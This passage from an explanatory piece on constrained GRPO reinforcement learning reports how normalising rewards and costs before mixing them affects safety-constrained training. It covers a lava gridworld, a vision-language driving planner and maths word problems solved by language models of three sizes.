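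Constrained GRPO normalises each signal separately before mixing them, so the chosen weights are the ones that take effect. Multiplying all the rewards by ten then doesn't change the policy's updates, because normalising removes the scale. But λ alone no longer gives how much reward offsets one unit of cost, as was also true of gradient balancing in the robot experiments. That amount now also depends on how much rewards and costs vary within each group. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but argue that it gives a steadier training signal.

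### Results on a grid, in driving and in mathematics

In the simplest test, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent had to stop occasionally to recharge its battery. The limits allowed it to be on lava 1% of the time and low on battery 1% of the time. When the program normalised first, training was steadier across five seeds, and both violation rates rose towards their limits as the agent used the risk it was allowed. When the program mixed first, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the weights chosen for them were small. That outcome would suit someone who puts safety strictly first, but the limits allowed more risk, and the agent learned less reliably.

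A likely cause is that many groups contained no successful runs early in training. Every reward in such a group is the same, so any differences in the mixture come from the costs. Normalising then scales those differences to the same size, whether the weight on lava is 0.01 or 1. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely when the program mixed rewards and costs before normalising.

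In the driving test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving at a time. The constraints required it to avoid causing collisions, stay on drivable ground and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The benchmark's overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks one of the main rules, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and similar measures. The table gives results on held-out scenes. The last column covers synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position and has to correct itself.

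| Method | No collision caused | On drivable ground | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned weights, normalised first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, mixed first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
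| PPO with learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising first improved the score on both sets of scenes. Learned weights also did much better than hand-tuned ones, but the researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights. That is a much weaker comparison than the one in the study by Spoor and colleagues, which tested 25 fixed multipliers. Using the overall score as the reward lowered the score on real scenes to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues explain that breaking a single rule reduces the reward to zero, so training gets no signal about anything else.

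None of the methods met all three targets on these scenes. Constrained GRPO had the highest overall score on real scenes, but it caused collisions in 4.3% of them, about three times the rate of PPO with learned multipliers. If avoiding collisions comes first, PPO is the better method here, although it makes slower progress and needs extra computing to train a critic.

The training curves show why the order of mixing and normalising matters. When the program mixed first, the weight for staying on drivable ground rose almost to 1, but the model never reached the target and kept improving its progress instead. When the program normalised first, the model stayed on drivable ground more often within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, it began to cause more collisions, and the collision weight rose sharply.

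For the mathematics test, the researchers used school word problems and language models of three sizes. They rewarded short answers and set minimum rates for correct answers, proper formatting and whole-number results. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems. GDPO, an existing method, also normalises each signal separately but doesn't learn multipliers.

| Model size | Required in training | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, mixed first | Constrained GRPO, normalised first | PPO with learned multipliers |
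|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than mixing first at every model size. The difference was largest for the biggest model, whose answers averaged only 120 tokens with mixing first and 257 with normalising first. When all the answers in a group are correct and properly formatted, they differ only in length, so mixing first gives brevity its full effect however small its weight.

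The constrained models met their targets on the training problems but fell short on the test problems. A multiplier responds only to violations measured during training, so it can't correct a gap that appears on new problems. Higher targets would leave a margin, but a target that is too high may be impossible to meet, which is why Girgis and colleagues had already adjusted the correctness target to each model's ability.

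An impossible target is especially harmful when the weights add up to one, because the z for that constraint keeps rising and its weight approaches 1 while the other weights shrink toward 0. For example, a driving model might have constraints on collisions and on staying in its lane. If z is 0 for both constraints and z_R is also 0, each signal has a third of the weight. If the lane constraint is impossible and its z rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, the weights on collisions and on reward both fall to 0.7%. The model may then start to break a collision limit that it could have kept. The collision constraint's z would begin to rise as well, but it would have to catch up with the lane constraint's z, which is still growing. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others in this way, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them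 during training.
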